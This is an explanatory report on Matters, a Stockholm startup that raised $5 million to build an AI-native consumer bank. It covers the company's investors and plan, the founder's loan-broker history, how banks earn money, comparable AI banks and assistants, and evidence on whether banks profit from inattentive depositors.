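# Matters, the Stockholm startup that raised $5 million to build an AI-native bank

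## What Matters is and what it announced

Matters is a Stockholm startup that plans to open a consumer bank built around artificial intelligence. Customers would pay a flat monthly fee for everyday banking, and the account would come with an AI adviser they could talk to about their spending and saving. Per Österström, who had earlier founded the Nordic loan broker Sambla, started the company in April 2026. It worked without publicity until mid-October, when it announced that it had raised $5 million. Tech.eu's *Matters emerges from stealth with $5M in pre-seed funding* (2026) reported the news on 15 October. Dina's *Stockholm startup Matters raises $5m pre-seed to build an AI-native bank* (2026), published on The Next Web a day later, gave the fullest account, covering who had invested and what the money was for.

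Matters is not yet a bank. It still has to apply for its licences, and most of what follows concerns a plan.

### The investors and the chair

The Swedish angel investor Jakob Johansson led the round. An angel is a private person who puts their own money into young companies. All the other backers Dina names are individuals too:

- Knut Frängsmyr is a former chief operating officer of Klarna, the Swedish payments company best known for letting shoppers pay later.
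- Douglas Stark co-founded Voi, which rents out electric scooters.
- Johan Bladh comes from Röko, a Swedish group that buys and holds smaller companies.
- Patrik Tran comes from Validio, which makes software for checking the quality of data.
- Per Widerström comes from the gambling group Evoke and used to chair Sambla.

Lars-Åke Norling has joined as chair. He ran Nordnet, a Swedish savings and investment platform, from 2019 until March 2026. His recent experience leading a supervised financial company with a large retail customer base is useful to Matters, which is about to ask regulators for permission to handle the public's money.

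Some of these people already knew each other. Sambla Group's *Per Widerström has been appointed new chairman of the board*, a press release issued after Sambla changed owners in 2021, also lists Widerström as a board member at Nordnet, which Norling was running at the time. At least one investor had therefore worked with both the founder and the chair before investing. This is normal for a first round, where there is little to judge except the people, but it makes the round better evidence of Österström's reputation among Swedish executives than of what a stranger would think of the business plan.

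### Sambla, and who pays a loan broker

Österström founded Sambla in 2014. A person who wants a loan, or wants to replace an expensive one, fills in a single application, which Sambla sends to several lenders. Each lender makes its own credit decision, and the applicant chooses among the offers. This leaves one credit inquiry on the applicant's record, whereas applying to several banks separately would add several and could lower the applicant's credit rating.

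Sambla itself neither lends nor takes deposits. In its response to a Swedish Finance Ministry proposal for stricter consumer credit rules, Sambla Group (2024) said it had about 40 partner lenders and that over 800,000 people used its service each year. The median interest rate on the loans it had brokered between 2019 and 2024 was 9.95 percent. The typical customer had a good credit rating and an income of about SEK 35,000–40,000 a month.

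The borrower pays nothing for the comparison. Lendo's *Stärkt konsumentskydd på kreditmarknaden* (2024), a rival broker's response to the same proposal, describes this usual arrangement, in which the banks pay the broker instead. Sambla's response gives no commission rates, but a broker with no loans or deposits of its own has to earn its money from these introductions.

A hypothetical example shows how that affects incentives. Someone owes SEK 200,000 at 14 percent, which costs SEK 28,000 a year in interest. Through a broker, they move the debt to a lender charging 9.95 percent, and the yearly interest falls to SEK 19,900. The borrower saves SEK 8,100 a year, the new lender gains a customer, and the broker collects a commission. If the same person also borrows an extra SEK 100,000 at the new rate, the yearly interest comes to SEK 29,850, more than they paid at the start. If the commission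 is proportional to the loan, the broker earns 50 percent more. So a broker can help a customer and still have a reason to prefer the bigger loan.

There is some evidence that loan brokers have acted on that reason. In 2023, Sweden's consumer agency examined telephone selling at six loan brokers, including Sambla. According to Lendo, the agency found serious failings, including sales methods that Swedish marketing law blacklists, and consumers described brokers calling them after they had asked them to stop. Lendo also notes that telephone sales staff often earn commission on the number or size of the loans they sell. Lendo competes with Sambla and was campaigning for a ban on such calls, so it had an interest in presenting the findings this way, and its summary does not distinguish between the brokers' conduct.

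It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Österström personally. The private equity firm Nordic Capital became Sambla's majority owner in 2021 and merged it with another broker, Advisa. Sambla Group's press release shows Österström still in charge after the merger. By September 2024, Erik Daniels was signing as chief executive.

Österström introduced Matters with the sentence "Banks earn more when consumers manage their money worse." His history gives the remark some weight, because he founded a company that lenders pay to bring them borrowers and knows the industry from the inside. But that company also did better when people borrowed more, or at least when they took out new loans more often. Readers may see Matters as a correction of that model or as a new sales pitch from the same industry. His career is compatible with both views, and only evidence about banks can show whether his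 remark is true.

Sambla Group also wants to become a bank. It said so when it moved into new offices under its current chief executive, Hans Skruvfors, and again when it hired a chief risk officer. A change in the law probably explains much of this ambition. *Lag om upphävande av lagen (2014:275) om viss verksamhet med konsumentkrediter* (2025), an act in Sweden's official statute series, Svensk författningssamling, abolished the separate licence for consumer credit firms from 1 July 2025. Existing licence holders could continue until the end of July 2026 or, if they had applied for a banking or financing licence by then, until the regulator had decided their case. Montin and Svensson, lawyers at DLA Piper, explain that a company brokering consumer loans now needs a licence as a bank or a credit market company unless it is exempt.

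In its 2024 response, Sambla Group argued against this change, partly on the ground that a broker forced to lend would be tempted to recommend its own loans even when others were better for the customer. Any bank that also offers advice faces this problem, including Matters with its built-in AI adviser. The flat fee looks like an attempt to deal with it. Österström could also end up competing with the company he founded.

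### The plan

According to Dina, Matters plans to charge customers a fixed monthly fee for everyday banking and an AI adviser that helps them spend more carefully and save more. It also plans to give customers cashback from the card fees that shops pay and from currency exchange fees, both of which a bank would normally keep. Tech.eu also describes personalised guidance and a subscription model.

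Matters plans to spend the $5 million on applying for licences, expanding across the EU and enlarging its 14-person team. It may also buy other companies. Once licensed, it would compete with established neobanks, which are banks or bank-like companies that serve customers through an app and have no branches. Dina gives the example of Revolut, which already operates across Europe.

That is a lot to do with $5 million. If each of the 14 employees costs an illustrative $120,000 a year, including taxes and overheads, staff would cost about $1.7 million a year. The $5 million would then last just under three years if Matters hired nobody else and had no other expenses. Hiring more staff and applying for several licences would shorten that considerably. For any sizeable acquisition, Matters would need to raise more money or pay in its own shares.

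Matters described even broader ambitions before the announcement. In a short recruitment text, it said it was "working globally" and gave its vision as making "financial wellbeing and wealth available to anyone". In October, Österström mentioned only financial wellbeing, and the expansion plan covered the EU. The wording of a job advertisement is weak evidence of a company's plans, so it is fairer to judge Matters by the October version.

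Matters said that its first consumer product would launch "in the coming weeks", but it had not yet applied for its licences. The first product is therefore probably not a bank account from Matters itself. It could be an advice app that works with accounts customers hold elsewhere, or an account or card that a licensed partner provides under the Matters name. The company has not confirmed either possibility.

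### How an ordinary consumer bank earns money

A consumer bank has five main sources of income, shown here with an imaginary customer and rates chosen for easy arithmetic. The first is the deposit margin, the gap between the interest the bank earns on deposits and the interest it pays on them. If the customer keeps SEK 50,000 in an account that pays no interest and the bank earns 2 percent on the money elsewhere, the bank makes SEK 1,000 a year. The second is lending. If the customer borrows SEK 100,000 at 9.95 percent and the bank pays 2 percent for the money it lends, it keeps SEK 7,950 a year before costs and loan losses. The third is interchange, the part of a shop's card charge that goes to the bank that issued the card. At 0.2 percent, card purchases of SEK 120,000 a year bring in SEK 240. The fourth is the currency markup. If the customer spends SEK 10,000 in another currency and the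 bank converts it at a rate 2 percent worse than the market rate, the bank makes SEK 200. The fifth is direct fees, such as those for an account, a card, an overdraft or a late payment.

For this customer, interest brings the bank SEK 8,950 a year, and interchange and currency markup together bring SEK 440. The ratio is not an average, and it would be very different for a customer with no loan and a nearly empty account. Still, interest matters a great deal to real Swedish banks. *Bankbarometern* (2023), a banking market survey by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, found that bank profitability had returned to its 2021 level after a dip in the first half of 2022, mainly because wider interest margins made income grow faster than costs.

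Matters has promised to hand back interchange and currency fees, the small items in the example. Dina reports no promise about deposit interest or lending. If Matters one day keeps a margin on deposits or sells loans, it will have some of the same reasons as other banks to want idle balances and large debts, even if it charges a flat fee.

### The money

A pre-seed round is the first outside money a startup raises, usually before it sells anything. Investors typically get shares, or a contract that turns into shares at a later round. They have no sales figures, so they are betting on the founders and the size of the market.

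The lead investor is an angel, which makes some difference. A venture fund invests money from others, such as pension funds and wealthy families, and has to return it within a set period, often around ten years. Its partners therefore need companies that can become very large in that time. They commonly ask for a board seat and reserve money to invest in later rounds. An angel invests his own money, so he can decide quickly and wait as long as he likes for a return. But few private individuals can keep financing a company once it needs tens of millions.

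Matters will have to raise more money if it wants a full banking licence. In its 2024 response, Sambla Group put the minimum capital for a credit institution at €5 million. Matters' $5 million round is worth about €4.3 million at the exchange rate that applied to a similar deal in April 2026, and the company will spend part of it on salaries before any regulator makes a decision.

The sum is nonetheless large compared with other first rounds in 2026. SolvaPay, a Stockholm company building payment systems for AI agents, raised €2.4 million in April in a round led by the venture firms Redstone and MS&AD Ventures, according to FinTech Global's *SolvaPay raises €2.4m for agentic payment layer* (2026). Porters, which makes AI software for banks' back offices, raised €2.7 million in February from a group led by the venture firm Earlybird, according to Tech.eu's *Porters closes €2.7M pre-seed funding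 for financial services backoffice software* (2026). Galdera, a Stockholm company that automates financial models for businesses, raised €1.5 million in March in a round led by J12 Ventures, according to Tech.eu's *Klarna veterans launch Galdera with €1.5M for AI financial modeling* (2026). Matters raised about 1.8 times as much as SolvaPay, 1.6 times as much as Porters and nearly three times as much as Galdera.

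Three rounds are too few to establish what is typical. The comparison also makes Matters look a little better than it should, because all three companies sell technology to businesses and none has announced a plan to hold consumers' deposits. Getting permission to do that is slow and expensive.

Extraordinary Money, a Melbourne startup building AI-native consumer finance products, is a closer match. Former staff of the Australian app bank Up founded it, and FinTech Australia's *Former Up Bank team raises $4 million for AI finance startup* puts its pre-seed round at $4 million, presumably in Australian dollars, which would make it clearly smaller than Matters' round. Two venture firms, Airtree Ventures and Triple Bubble, led it. In all four cases, professional funds led the investment and angels mostly joined them, whereas an angel led Matters' round. Österström may have preferred that, or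 funds may have declined, but public information doesn't show which.

Matters has also not published a valuation, so outsiders can't work out how much of the company the investors bought. Solace Care, which handles the paperwork after a death, published its valuation in August 2026. It raised €2.1 million, or just over SEK 23 million, in a pre-seed round that valued it at about SEK 110 million, as Hannasdotter reported in *Death tech-bolag tar in 23 miljoner* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the investors got about 21 percent. On the same terms Matters would be worth about $24 million, but this calculation uses another company's deal and does not estimate what Johansson and the others agreed to.

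### Since October, and what is still undisclosed

By early December 2026, seven weeks after the announcement, no news outlet had reported a product launch or a price. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the promised "in the coming weeks" is vague and a startup may first release its product quietly to a small group of testers.

Dina states outright that the company has not named its licences or its first countries. The other items below are also missing from his account:

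- the type of licence Matters will apply for
- the country where it will launch first
- the monthly price
- what the first product does, and who will hold customers' money if it involves any
- the company's valuation and the size of each investor's stake
- the AI models behind the adviser, and who supplies them
- whether the adviser can move money or only make suggestions
- who keeps the interest earned on deposits

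## What makes a bank "AI-native"

No law defines an AI-native bank, and companies use the term for quite different things. The most useful meaning is a bank that its founders designed around AI systems from the start, as opposed to one that adds them to existing products and processes. That still leaves open what the AI does. There are at least four places for it in a bank:

- In the conversation with the customer, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary words) answers questions about last month's spending or prepares a payment.
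- In decisions about the customer, a model estimates whether someone will repay a loan, flags a card purchase as likely fraud or sets a price.
- In back-office operations, AI checks identity documents, compares names with sanctions lists and sorts complaints.
- In the writing of the bank's software, AI produces and tests code, which engineers then approve.

One way to test whether a bank is AI-native is to imagine switching its AI off. If the bank would have to stop operating or hire a lot of people, it depends on AI rather than just having it as a feature.

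How much a bank would lose without AI depends on what the AI does. If its developers could no longer use AI to write code, the existing software would keep running and only new features would arrive more slowly. Customers who lost a chat assistant would have to go back to menus and buttons, provided the app still had them. Using AI for credit and fraud decisions does little to distinguish an AI-native bank, because ordinary banks have long used statistical models for both without being called AI-native.

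The difference AI makes is clearest in back-office work and customer support. A bank with 100,000 customers who each contact support three times a year, for ten minutes at a time, would need 50,000 hours of support work a year, or about 33 full-time employees working 1,500 hours each. If AI handled 90 percent of the contacts, the bank would need only three or four people, but it would have to find 30 more if it lost the AI.

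### Ryt Bank

Ryt Bank, which opened in Malaysia in August 2025, has made conversation its main selling point. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Banking Done Right*, call it the world's first licensed AI-native bank. Several of them work at YTL AI Labs, which developed the bank's language model, and one also works at the bank, so the description is more or less Ryt's own.

To make a payment, the customer types something like "Transfer RM10 to Mike" or uploads a picture of a bill. The system screens the message for misuse, such as an attempt to extract its hidden instructions, and then classifies it as a payment, a lookup or a general question. For a payment, it identifies the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference, and prompts the customer for anything missing. The bank's back-end system checks the payment against the balance, transfer limits and money-laundering rules.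 Before any money moves, the customer sees a summary and has to approve, edit or decline it. Payments above RM250 also need proof of identity, such as a password or fingerprint.

Chua and colleagues report that a transfer in an ordinary banking app takes five to eight screens and 30 to 45 seconds. They report that Ryt's model made things up in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases, mostly when customers asked general questions about the bank. They describe such errors as rare in payments but give no separate rate.

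Ryt had just over 50,000 users when the paper was written. By April 2026 it had 1.2 million, and nearly half had tried the AI, according to The Star's *Ryt Bank tops 1.2mil users in just over seven months* (2026). In August it had more than 1.5 million, and customers had used the AI over 10 million times in the bank's first year, according to The Star's *Ryt Bank marks first anniversary with 1.5mil customers* (2026).

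These are the bank's own figures, but they suggest that most customers could carry on banking if Ryt switched off its AI, although Ryt would lose what it is known for. As of April, more than half of its users had never tried the AI. Ryt processed over 25 million transactions in its first seven months, far more than the number of times customers used the AI in the whole year, and some of those uses were questions rather than payments. Unless people often made several payments in one chat, most transactions must have happened outside the chat, for example when someone paid by card.

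### Solaris and Lockwood

The German bank Solaris uses the same label for automation that customers never see. It supplies accounts and cards that other companies offer under their own names. In March 2026, it announced that it would become "Europe's first AI-native bank" (Solaris, 2026). AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, would handle its operational processes, while humans remained responsible for control and governance.

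Solaris chief executive Steffen Jentsch said in Tech.eu's *Huge wave coming over financial services industry* that he got the idea from German factories where only a handful of people supervised the robots. Solaris combines well-known language models with its own AI systems. Jentsch called their precision in spotting suspicious transactions "incredible", but gave no error rates.

Solaris also cut about 20 percent of its 400 staff, consistent with the 80 jobs reported in PYMNTS's *Solaris Cuts 80 Jobs Amid Transformation Into ‘AI-Native Bank’*. If agents now do the work of those 80 people, Solaris would be in trouble without the agents, so it passes the test. But it had already lost important clients, cut jobs and needed a rescue funding round, so it might have made these cuts anyway, though Jentsch denies using AI as an excuse. Solaris is also ten years old and was not designed around AI,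 although it says it is rebuilding its processes from the ground up.

The new strategy has not ended Solaris's problems with BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, which still has to approve new clients. Two existing clients, the motoring association ADAC and the stock exchange group Boerse Stuttgart, bring in around 80 percent of revenue, and Solaris has moved its target for making a profit from 2027 to 2028. AI may lower its costs, but its growth still depends on BaFin's approval. Matters, which has yet to win a regulator's trust, should probably pay more attention to that dependence than to the talk of robots.

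Another new bank may be on the way in Britain. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Starling Founder Launches Agentic AI-Focused Bank Lockwood* (2026) reported that Anne Boden, who founded the British app bank Starling, was starting a bank focused on AI agents. Lockwood has no product to examine yet, so it is too early to apply the test to it. Norman (2026) reported in *Starling founder Boden sells stake at cut-price £1.7bn valuation* that Boden had just sold her 2.7 percent of Starling at a valuation of £1.7 billion, which would give her about £46 million before tax. If she put a quarter of that into Lockwood, the new bank would have more money than Matters raised.

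### Assistants inside existing apps

Revolut, Starling, Lloyds and Nordea have added AI products to apps that already worked without them. Starling introduced its assistant in March (Starling Bank, *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant*, 2026). Revolut began releasing AIR across Europe on 1 September (IT Finanzmagazin, *Revolut bringt mit AIR einen KI-Assistenten auf den Markt*, 2026). Lloyds tested its assistant on 7,000 employees and planned a public launch for early 2026 (FStech, *Lloyds pilots agentic AI assistant for mobile customers*). Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, chose a news summary as its first AI product for customers.

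| Product | What it does | Can it move money? |
|---|---|---|
| Starling Assistant | Answers questions about spending and bills, sets up savings goals and budgets, explains how to get specialist help | Yes, between a customer's own "Spaces", the pots into which they divide their balance |
| Revolut AIR | Answers questions about spending and investments, manages subscriptions, blocks lost cards, plans trips | It can book accommodation; the launch announcement lists no transfers to other people |
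| Lloyds's assistant | Explains spending, gives guidance on savings and investments, passes customers to human experts | Not among the two features planned for the first release |
| Nordea's AI News Summary | Selects and summarises market news based on a customer's holdings, activity and watchlists | No |

A Starling customer can tell the assistant they need £500 for a trip to Paris in July, and it works out the monthly amount and sets up the transfers. If it gets the sum wrong, the money is still in the customer's account. Ryt's system can send money to someone else, and the approval step matters so much there because a mistake is much harder to undo.

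Starling's deputy chief information officer, Frederic Laurent, told TechRadar in August 2026 that customer adoption was "not yet" as strong as it could be. Some customers did not know what to ask the assistant, so Starling started offering ready-made prompts. Older customers and those new to Starling used the assistant most, which surprised the bank. Laurent said payments by AI agents were still to come.

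All four banks would keep working if these products disappeared. But they use AI for more than talking to customers. Starling reportedly planned to cut about 130 jobs as it automated roles and reorganised (PYMNTS, *Starling Bank Cuts 130 Jobs Amid AI Adoption and Restructuring*, 2026). Lloyds wants to use AI to cut £2 billion in costs (Norman, *‘It’s going to impact work’*, 2026).

Sweden's big banks have also been working on AI that customers don't see. *Europas banker lyfter AI till toppen* (Colliander, 2026) found that SEB had an AI analytics team inside its business and retail division and had recruited someone to expand its use of generative AI. Swedbank had a head of its "Group AI Accelerator". These banks could therefore come to depend on AI in their operations without calling themselves AI-native.

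### Where Matters fits

The only AI Matters has described is its adviser, so on the public evidence its AI is for conversations with customers. Without the adviser, Matters could still charge a flat fee, offer a card and pay cashback from interchange and currency fees, which would make it a neobank with unusual pricing. The announced plan therefore fails the switch-off test, even though customers would lose much of what they were paying for.

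The small team may be a sign of wider use of AI, since fourteen people would find it hard to write a bank's software, prepare several licence applications and support customers without a lot of automation. Matters probably uses AI to write code already, and it may intend to use it in operations. But team size is fairly weak evidence, because startups are usually small before they launch and a licensed partner could do much of the work at first. Matters' headcount when it has 100,000 customers will be far better evidence.

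It has also announced nothing about AI in credit decisions. That would matter only if it began to lend.

### ChatGPT and Claude as competitors

People don't need a new bank to talk to an AI about money. FStech cites a Lloyds survey in which 56 percent of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Six in ten of those users, or about a third of all adults, had used ChatGPT. The survey also found that 80 percent worried about inaccurate or outdated information and 69 percent about advice that wasn't personal enough. Lloyds had a reason to highlight these worries because it was promoting its own assistant as the answer to both.

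ChatGPT can now read data from users' financial accounts, at least in the United States. In May 2026, OpenAI let Pro subscribers connect accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks (Quartz, 2026). ChatGPT can then show them their spending, subscriptions, upcoming bills and investments. It can only read the data. According to OpenAI's guidance to users, it cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, or open or close accounts.

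Some European companies have built their own connections to AI assistants. One of them, the German investment platform Scalable Capital, goes further and lets customers make trades and set up savings plans through Claude and ChatGPT, according to *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026). OpenAI's list of prohibited actions presumably covers its own finance feature, while Scalable's connection gives the assistant access to functions that Scalable controls.

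Some business accounts now connect to AI assistants as well. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finom lässt Claude und ChatGPT ins Geschäftskonto schauen* (2026) reports that Finom, an e-money institution, connected its accounts to Claude and ChatGPT in October. Finom used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI programs to outside services. The assistants can only read the accounts for now, but Finom plans to let them take actions that the user approves. A month later its competitor Holvi announced a similar connection, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Holvi* (2026).

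If consumer banks in Sweden did the same, people could keep their current bank and ask ChatGPT or Claude for advice. Matters would then have to show that its adviser was worth the monthly fee. The adviser could be more useful than a general assistant if it can act on the account as well as read it, but Matters has not said whether it will be able to.

Revolut is working with OpenAI, a possible competitor. It offers its own assistant and includes three months to a year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper ChatGPT subscription, in its paid plans (Stanciuc, 2026, *Revolut partners with OpenAI to bundle ChatGPT Go into its subscriptions*). Matters will be asking people to pay for an AI adviser while Revolut gives its subscribers two assistants, one for a limited time.

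European policy may affect this competition too. In *AI's Back Door to Finance*, Nolan (2026) argues that Europe is abandoning plans to open financial data just as AI arrives, and that American technology companies could gain the most. Less open data would also hurt Matters if its first product is an advice app for accounts held elsewhere, because the app would know less about each customer.

### Can bigger banks copy the adviser?

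Sceptics can reasonably say that "AI-native" is a marketing label and that rivals with millions of customers can copy an AI adviser. Ryt and Solaris apply the term to very different things, and Lloyds and Starling each announced the "UK's first" agentic financial assistant. Starling built its assistant on Google's Gemini models, which other companies can pay to use. Revolut released its assistant, AIR, six weeks before Matters announced itself.

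Existing banks also have data that a startup lacks. Starling is developing its own banking model with the chip company Nvidia, using more than 15 billion anonymised transactions, according to DIGIT's *Starling Claims UK First With Sovereign Banking AI Model* (2026). Matters can use a new customer's own account history to give useful advice, but it has no comparable record of how millions of other people spend.

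A new bank like Matters has no old systems to work around, which gives it at best a head start over established banks. Jentsch says that AI is easier to add to a flexible, modular system than to a centralised older one. Changing an established bank is also expensive. Swedbank's 2026 reorganisation removes about 550 positions and costs SEK 1.3 billion this year, according to Colliander, and the bank expects to save around SEK 1 billion a year from 2028. Matters avoids that expense, but Swedbank would recover it in little more than a year once the full savings begin. Having no old systems is hardly an advantage over Revolut or Starling, which built their systems for app banking from the start.

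A better argument for a new bank is that it has no old revenue to protect. The imaginary customer described earlier keeps SEK 50,000 in an account without interest, which earns the bank SEK 1,000 a year. A good adviser would tell that customer to move most of the money to a savings account that pays interest, perhaps at another bank. If a bank had a million such customers and they all moved the full amount, it would lose SEK 1 billion a year. Its managers therefore have much less reason to offer an assistant that finds customers a better savings account than one that adds up their grocery spending.

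Matters doesn't make money from customers' inattention, so it can give that advice without losing income. A larger rival could copy the software in months and still be unwilling to give the same advice. But this advantage depends on how Matters charges, and it would shrink if Matters started keeping a deposit margin of its own. It is also worth much less if existing banks don't make much money from customers' inattention.

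## Do banks earn more when customers manage money badly?

The case for Matters rests on Österström's remark that "Banks earn more when consumers manage their money worse." He did not spell out the reasoning in the comments Dina reported, but it can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Part of a bank's income comes from customer behaviour that customers could avoid.
2. That income grows as customers manage their money worse.
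3. Banks therefore have little reason to help customers do better.
4. A bank that lives on a flat fee would help them more.

The first three steps are about banks that already exist, so there is evidence to check them against. The last is a prediction.

### Savings that earn almost nothing

In Sweden, the clearest example of avoidable behaviour is leaving savings in an account that pays little or no interest. When the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, began raising its policy rate from zero in April 2022, the average deposit rate was close to the policy rate. By September 2025, when the Riksbank signalled that it had finished cutting rates, deposits paid on average 1.5 percentage points less than the policy rate and 1 point less than Stibor, a reference rate for lending between Swedish banks.

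Finansinspektionen's *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026) gives two reasons for the gap. Banks raised savings account rates by less than the policy rate rose, and many customers probably kept large sums in payment accounts that paid no interest. The big banks hold much of the country's deposits and pay some of the lowest rates, which pulls the average rate down further.

One percentage point on a balance of SEK 50,000 is SEK 500 a year, which may not seem worth an afternoon of paperwork. Swedish households had about SEK 2,600 billion in the banks in 2023, and one percentage point of that is SEK 26 billion a year.

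Rates have stayed low since then. *Snitträntor i maj* (2026), from the commercial loan comparison company Zmarta, puts the average savings account rate in May at 0.47 percent, though this is not an official figure. Zmarta's *Snitträntor oktober* (2025) reports that savings rates fell by 0.12 percentage points that month and mortgage rates by 0.11. Zmarta's household economist accused banks of widening their margins by cutting savings rates more, but the difference is far too small to support the accusation. It is more telling that several big banks were paying no interest on savings accounts.

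Only part of the deposit margin is avoidable. People need some money in a payment account for rent and bills, and banks have to pay for apps, cards and staff. A fairer measure is the difference between what someone's savings earn and what they would earn in the best comparable account. In 2023, the three institutions with the highest rates on instant-access accounts paid 2.73 percentage points more than the three with the lowest. According to Finansinspektionen's *Inlåning, utlåning och bankernas marginaler*, someone who moved SEK 50,000 from the lowest rate to the highest would have earned SEK 1,365 more in a year. Interest rates were much higher then, so the gain is probably smaller now.

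Between April 2022 and July 2023, the interbank rate Stibor rose by 3.6 percentage points and the average deposit rate by only 1.9, although comparing savings accounts and opening a new one had become easy. Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator, leans towards blaming inattentive customers rather than a lack of competition between banks. It suspects that people had stopped caring about rates during years of zero interest. It also found that rates on companies' deposits had risen almost twice as much as rates on households' deposits. Companies know more about the terms and are more willing to switch, though they also have larger sums to bargain with.

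Competition authorities put more weight on market structure. Sweden's competition authority, Konkurrensverket (2023), noted that the four biggest banking groups have a very strong position, and that lock-in and low customer mobility have been seen as explanations for high fees and margins. Norway's authority, Konkurransetilsynet, found weak competition for deposits, above all for existing customers, in *Konkurransen i innskuddsmarkedet 2025* (2025). It described banks selling nearly identical accounts, easily seeing each other's prices and moving their rates in parallel. It had no evidence of explicit collusion, but such a market makes it easy for banks to coordinate without an explicit agreement.

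An adviser can fix customers' inattention, but it can't make the big banks compete. If those banks all pay close to zero interest, a customer who compares only them will gain very little. The adviser would have to send people to smaller banks, or Matters would have to pay a good rate itself.

### Sleepy depositors in the United States

In *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (2025), the American researchers Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues tried to work out how much customers' inattention is worth to banks. They used records of account openings and closures from Fiserv, a company that runs account systems for banks. The first version covered 12 million accounts at 89 banks and credit unions, and they later extended the data to over 900 banks. New accounts made up only 5 to 15 percent of all accounts each year. Only 17 percent of closures involved a customer leaving for better terms, according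 to *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* (2026), a summary from NBER, the research organisation that published the study. More often, the customer had moved or died.

The researchers then built a model in which every depositor is either awake or asleep in a given year. Those who are awake choose the best bank, while those who are asleep stay where they are. A bank can either "invest" by paying a high rate to attract people who are awake, or "harvest" by paying a low rate to people who won't notice. It isn't obvious which is more profitable, because sleepy customers are easy to underpay but also worth more to attract, since they stay for years.

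Egan and colleagues estimate that in any year about 94 percent of American depositors don't reconsider where they keep their money, and that banks earn more as a result. Banks' average markup on deposits was 0.68 percent a year, and it would have been 0.32 percent if every depositor had been paying attention. On a $10,000 deposit, that is $68 a year instead of $32. The markup rose with interest rates, from 0.31 percent when rates were near zero to 1.27 percent in 2023, when they were above 5 percent. Sweden's deposit gap also widened as rates rose.

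The model counts people as asleep whether they never think about their savings or have decided that switching is too much trouble. The second group may not be managing money badly, since giving up $36 a year to avoid an afternoon of forms can be a sensible choice. Using an app doesn't seem to make people more likely to switch. Accounts with online banking had lower turnover than others, partly because their owners had less reason to switch when they moved house.

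The 94 percent figure should not be applied to Sweden. Finance Sweden, the banks' trade association, raises a reasonable objection in its *Rapport om bankkonkurrensen* (2025), which cites the European Commission's finding that Sweden had the highest share of customers who changed providers of financial products between 2017 and 2022. The report also puts the four largest banks' share of the Swedish market at 64 percent, compared with 75 to 89 percent in Denmark, Norway, Finland, France and the Netherlands. But the switching figure covers financial products of all types, and people can shop around for a mortgage while ignoring their savings account. Finansinspektionen suspects that they do, because a mortgage usually involves much more money.

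### Who pays for credit card rewards

Banks also earn money from avoidable behaviour through credit cards, at least in the United States. Many American cards give cashback, points or air miles on every purchase. Customers who pay their bill in full each month get these rewards for free, while those who carry debt may pay more in interest than they get back.

*Who Pays for Your Rewards?* (Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues, 2022) compares credit cards with and without rewards, using Federal Reserve data covering nearly all American credit card accounts. It matches customers of the same bank who lived in the same postal area and had similar incomes and credit scores, and calculates each card's rewards minus interest and fees. Customers with the lowest credit scores did $5.40 a month worse on a reward card than on a similar ordinary card, while those with the highest scores did $16 a month better.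 Nationwide, this moved about $15.1 billion a year from less careful customers to more careful ones.

Among people with low credit scores, those with high incomes lost the most, $12.80 a month, so the poor are not simply paying for the rich. When banks raised customers' credit limits without being asked, people with reward cards increased their spending more than people with ordinary cards, whatever their credit score. Those with high scores paid off the extra spending, while those with low scores were left with more debt.

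The study's weak point is that it uses credit scores to measure financial skill, when a low score can also come from losing a job or falling ill. Agarwal and colleagues partly address this by looking at a mistake that illness doesn't explain very well. People with several cards at the same bank should make the minimum payments and then pay off the card with the highest interest rate first. On reward cards, customers with the lowest scores put up to 14 percent of their payments on the wrong card, compared with 6 percent for those with the highest scores.

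The dollar amounts don't apply to Sweden. Card fees help fund rewards, and the EU caps those fees well below American levels. Unsecured borrowing is also a small part of Swedish household debt. According to Finansinspektionen, household loans totaled just over SEK 5,000 billion at the end of 2025. A little over SEK 300 billion of that was loans for consumption, and most of the rest was mortgages. In Sweden, idle savings are therefore better evidence for Österström's claim than credit cards.

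### Why the worst borrowers are not the most profitable

A bank's income from loans can't keep rising as its customers get worse with money, contrary to what Österström's remark suggests, because people who manage their money badly enough stop paying.

The table shows yearly amounts in SEK for three imaginary credit card customers. The bank charges 18 percent interest on debt that customers carry over from month to month, pays 3 percent for the money it lends, and loses the whole debt if a customer defaults. The table leaves out card charges and administration.

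| Customer | Average debt | Interest | Late fees | Cost of funding | Chance of default | Expected loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full every month | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0% | 0 | −150 |
| Carries debt, sometimes pays late | 40,000 | 7,200 | 200 | 1,200 | 2% | 800 | 5,400 |
| Borrows to pay other debts | 60,000 | 10,800 | 600 | 1,800 | 20% | 12,000 | −2,400 |

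The bank earns the most from the middle customer. The third customer pays more interest and fees, but a 20 percent risk of default wipes out the gain. The bank would break even if that risk were 16 percent and make SEK 3,600 if it were 10 percent. So the bank wants this customer to borrow a lot, as long as they keep paying.

Real profits on American cards follow the same pattern. Agarwal and colleagues counted interest, fees and card charges as income, then subtracted rewards, funding costs and unpaid debts. Profits were highest for customers with mid-range credit scores. A reward card brought the bank $15.30 more than an ordinary card from customers with fairly low scores, compared with $4.10 more from those with the lowest scores and $1.30 more from those with the highest.

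A lender can still make money from very risky customers if it charges them enough. At 30 percent interest, the third customer in the table would bring an expected profit of SEK 4,800. Swedish consumer credit firms, which specialised in small, expensive loans, worked roughly like this. In 2024, 5.2 percent of their borrowers had new debts registered with Kronofogden, the state debt collection agency, compared with 0.4 percent of consumer loan customers at the big banks.

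Sweden has made that business harder. It has abolished these firms' separate licence, and it now caps interest at 20 percentage points above a reference rate and limits the total cost of a loan to the amount borrowed. With a reference rate of 2 percent, the highest legal rate would be 22 percent, and the bank in the example would only break even on the third customer. The cap therefore gives lenders more reason to avoid people in serious trouble, but they still have as much reason to lend to people who carry moderate debts for years.

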